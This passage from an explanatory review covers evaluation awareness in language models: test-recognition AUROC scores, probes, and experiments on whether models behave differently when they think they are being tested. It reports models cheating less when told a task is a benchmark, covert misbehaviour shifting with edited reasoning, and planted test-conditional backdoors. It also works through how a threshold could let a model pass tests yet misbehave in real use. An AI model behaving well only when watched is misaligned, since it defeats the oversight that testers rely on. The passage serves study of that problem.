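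The defender still has to find examples of the trigger. For triggers that required several phrases to appear together, Kaneko tried an existing method that uses the model's weights to search for likely phrases. When the trigger had one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

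### How well models recognise tests

Any reliable difference between tests and real use can trigger the failure, so a model that can tell them apart doesn't need a secret key. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, and usually measure it by showing a model conversation transcripts and asking which were tests. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

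Needham and colleagues (2025) found evaluation-awareness scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 newer records and measured scores from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

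These scores translate roughly into ε and δ. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its rating of how real a conversation seems exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers ε, because fewer tests pass as real, but it also lowers δ, because fewer real conversations pass. Assume that the ratings of tests and of real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.89, a threshold that lets one test in 1,000 pass as real would let the model misbehave in about 9% of real conversations. A threshold that lets one test in a million pass would reduce that to about 0.13%. To combine an ε of one in a million with a δ of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the model would need an AUROC of about 0.9996.

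Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, and they don't know how often models think about tests unprompted. What a model writes doesn't reliably show this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on six open models to separate test prompts from real ones. At each model's best layer, the probe did this with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the probes barely predicted which answers would contain one. A tester who reads only a model's reasoning could therefore miss much of its awareness, but a probe with an AUROC not far above 0.7 would also make many mistakes.

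### Whether models behave differently when they do

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour in response. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

Several experiments have changed a model's awareness of being tested and observed the effect on its behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work involving the safety laboratory Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn describes editing a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed the model's remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Other researchers adjusted models' internal activity instead. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*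 (2026), in a 2025 experiment of this kind, the size and even the direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied from model to model.

The same technique may give testers a way round the problem. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they knew which behaviour they had planted. A tester with an unfamiliar model can't be sure that the adjustment has worked.

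In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. Tests like these would exaggerate a model's failures, so they don't make a record without failures less convincing.

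*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and the newer Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the runs are independent, a tester needs eight of them for a 95% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat without the line, but 42 with it.

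For most tests, nobody has measured the size of this effect. When Anthropic reviewed its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity, a judge model classified 43% of the transcripts as cases where Mythos had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. For Claude Opus 5.5 the share was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the change in Mythos's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a tester can't correct an audit's success rate for the model's awareness. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.
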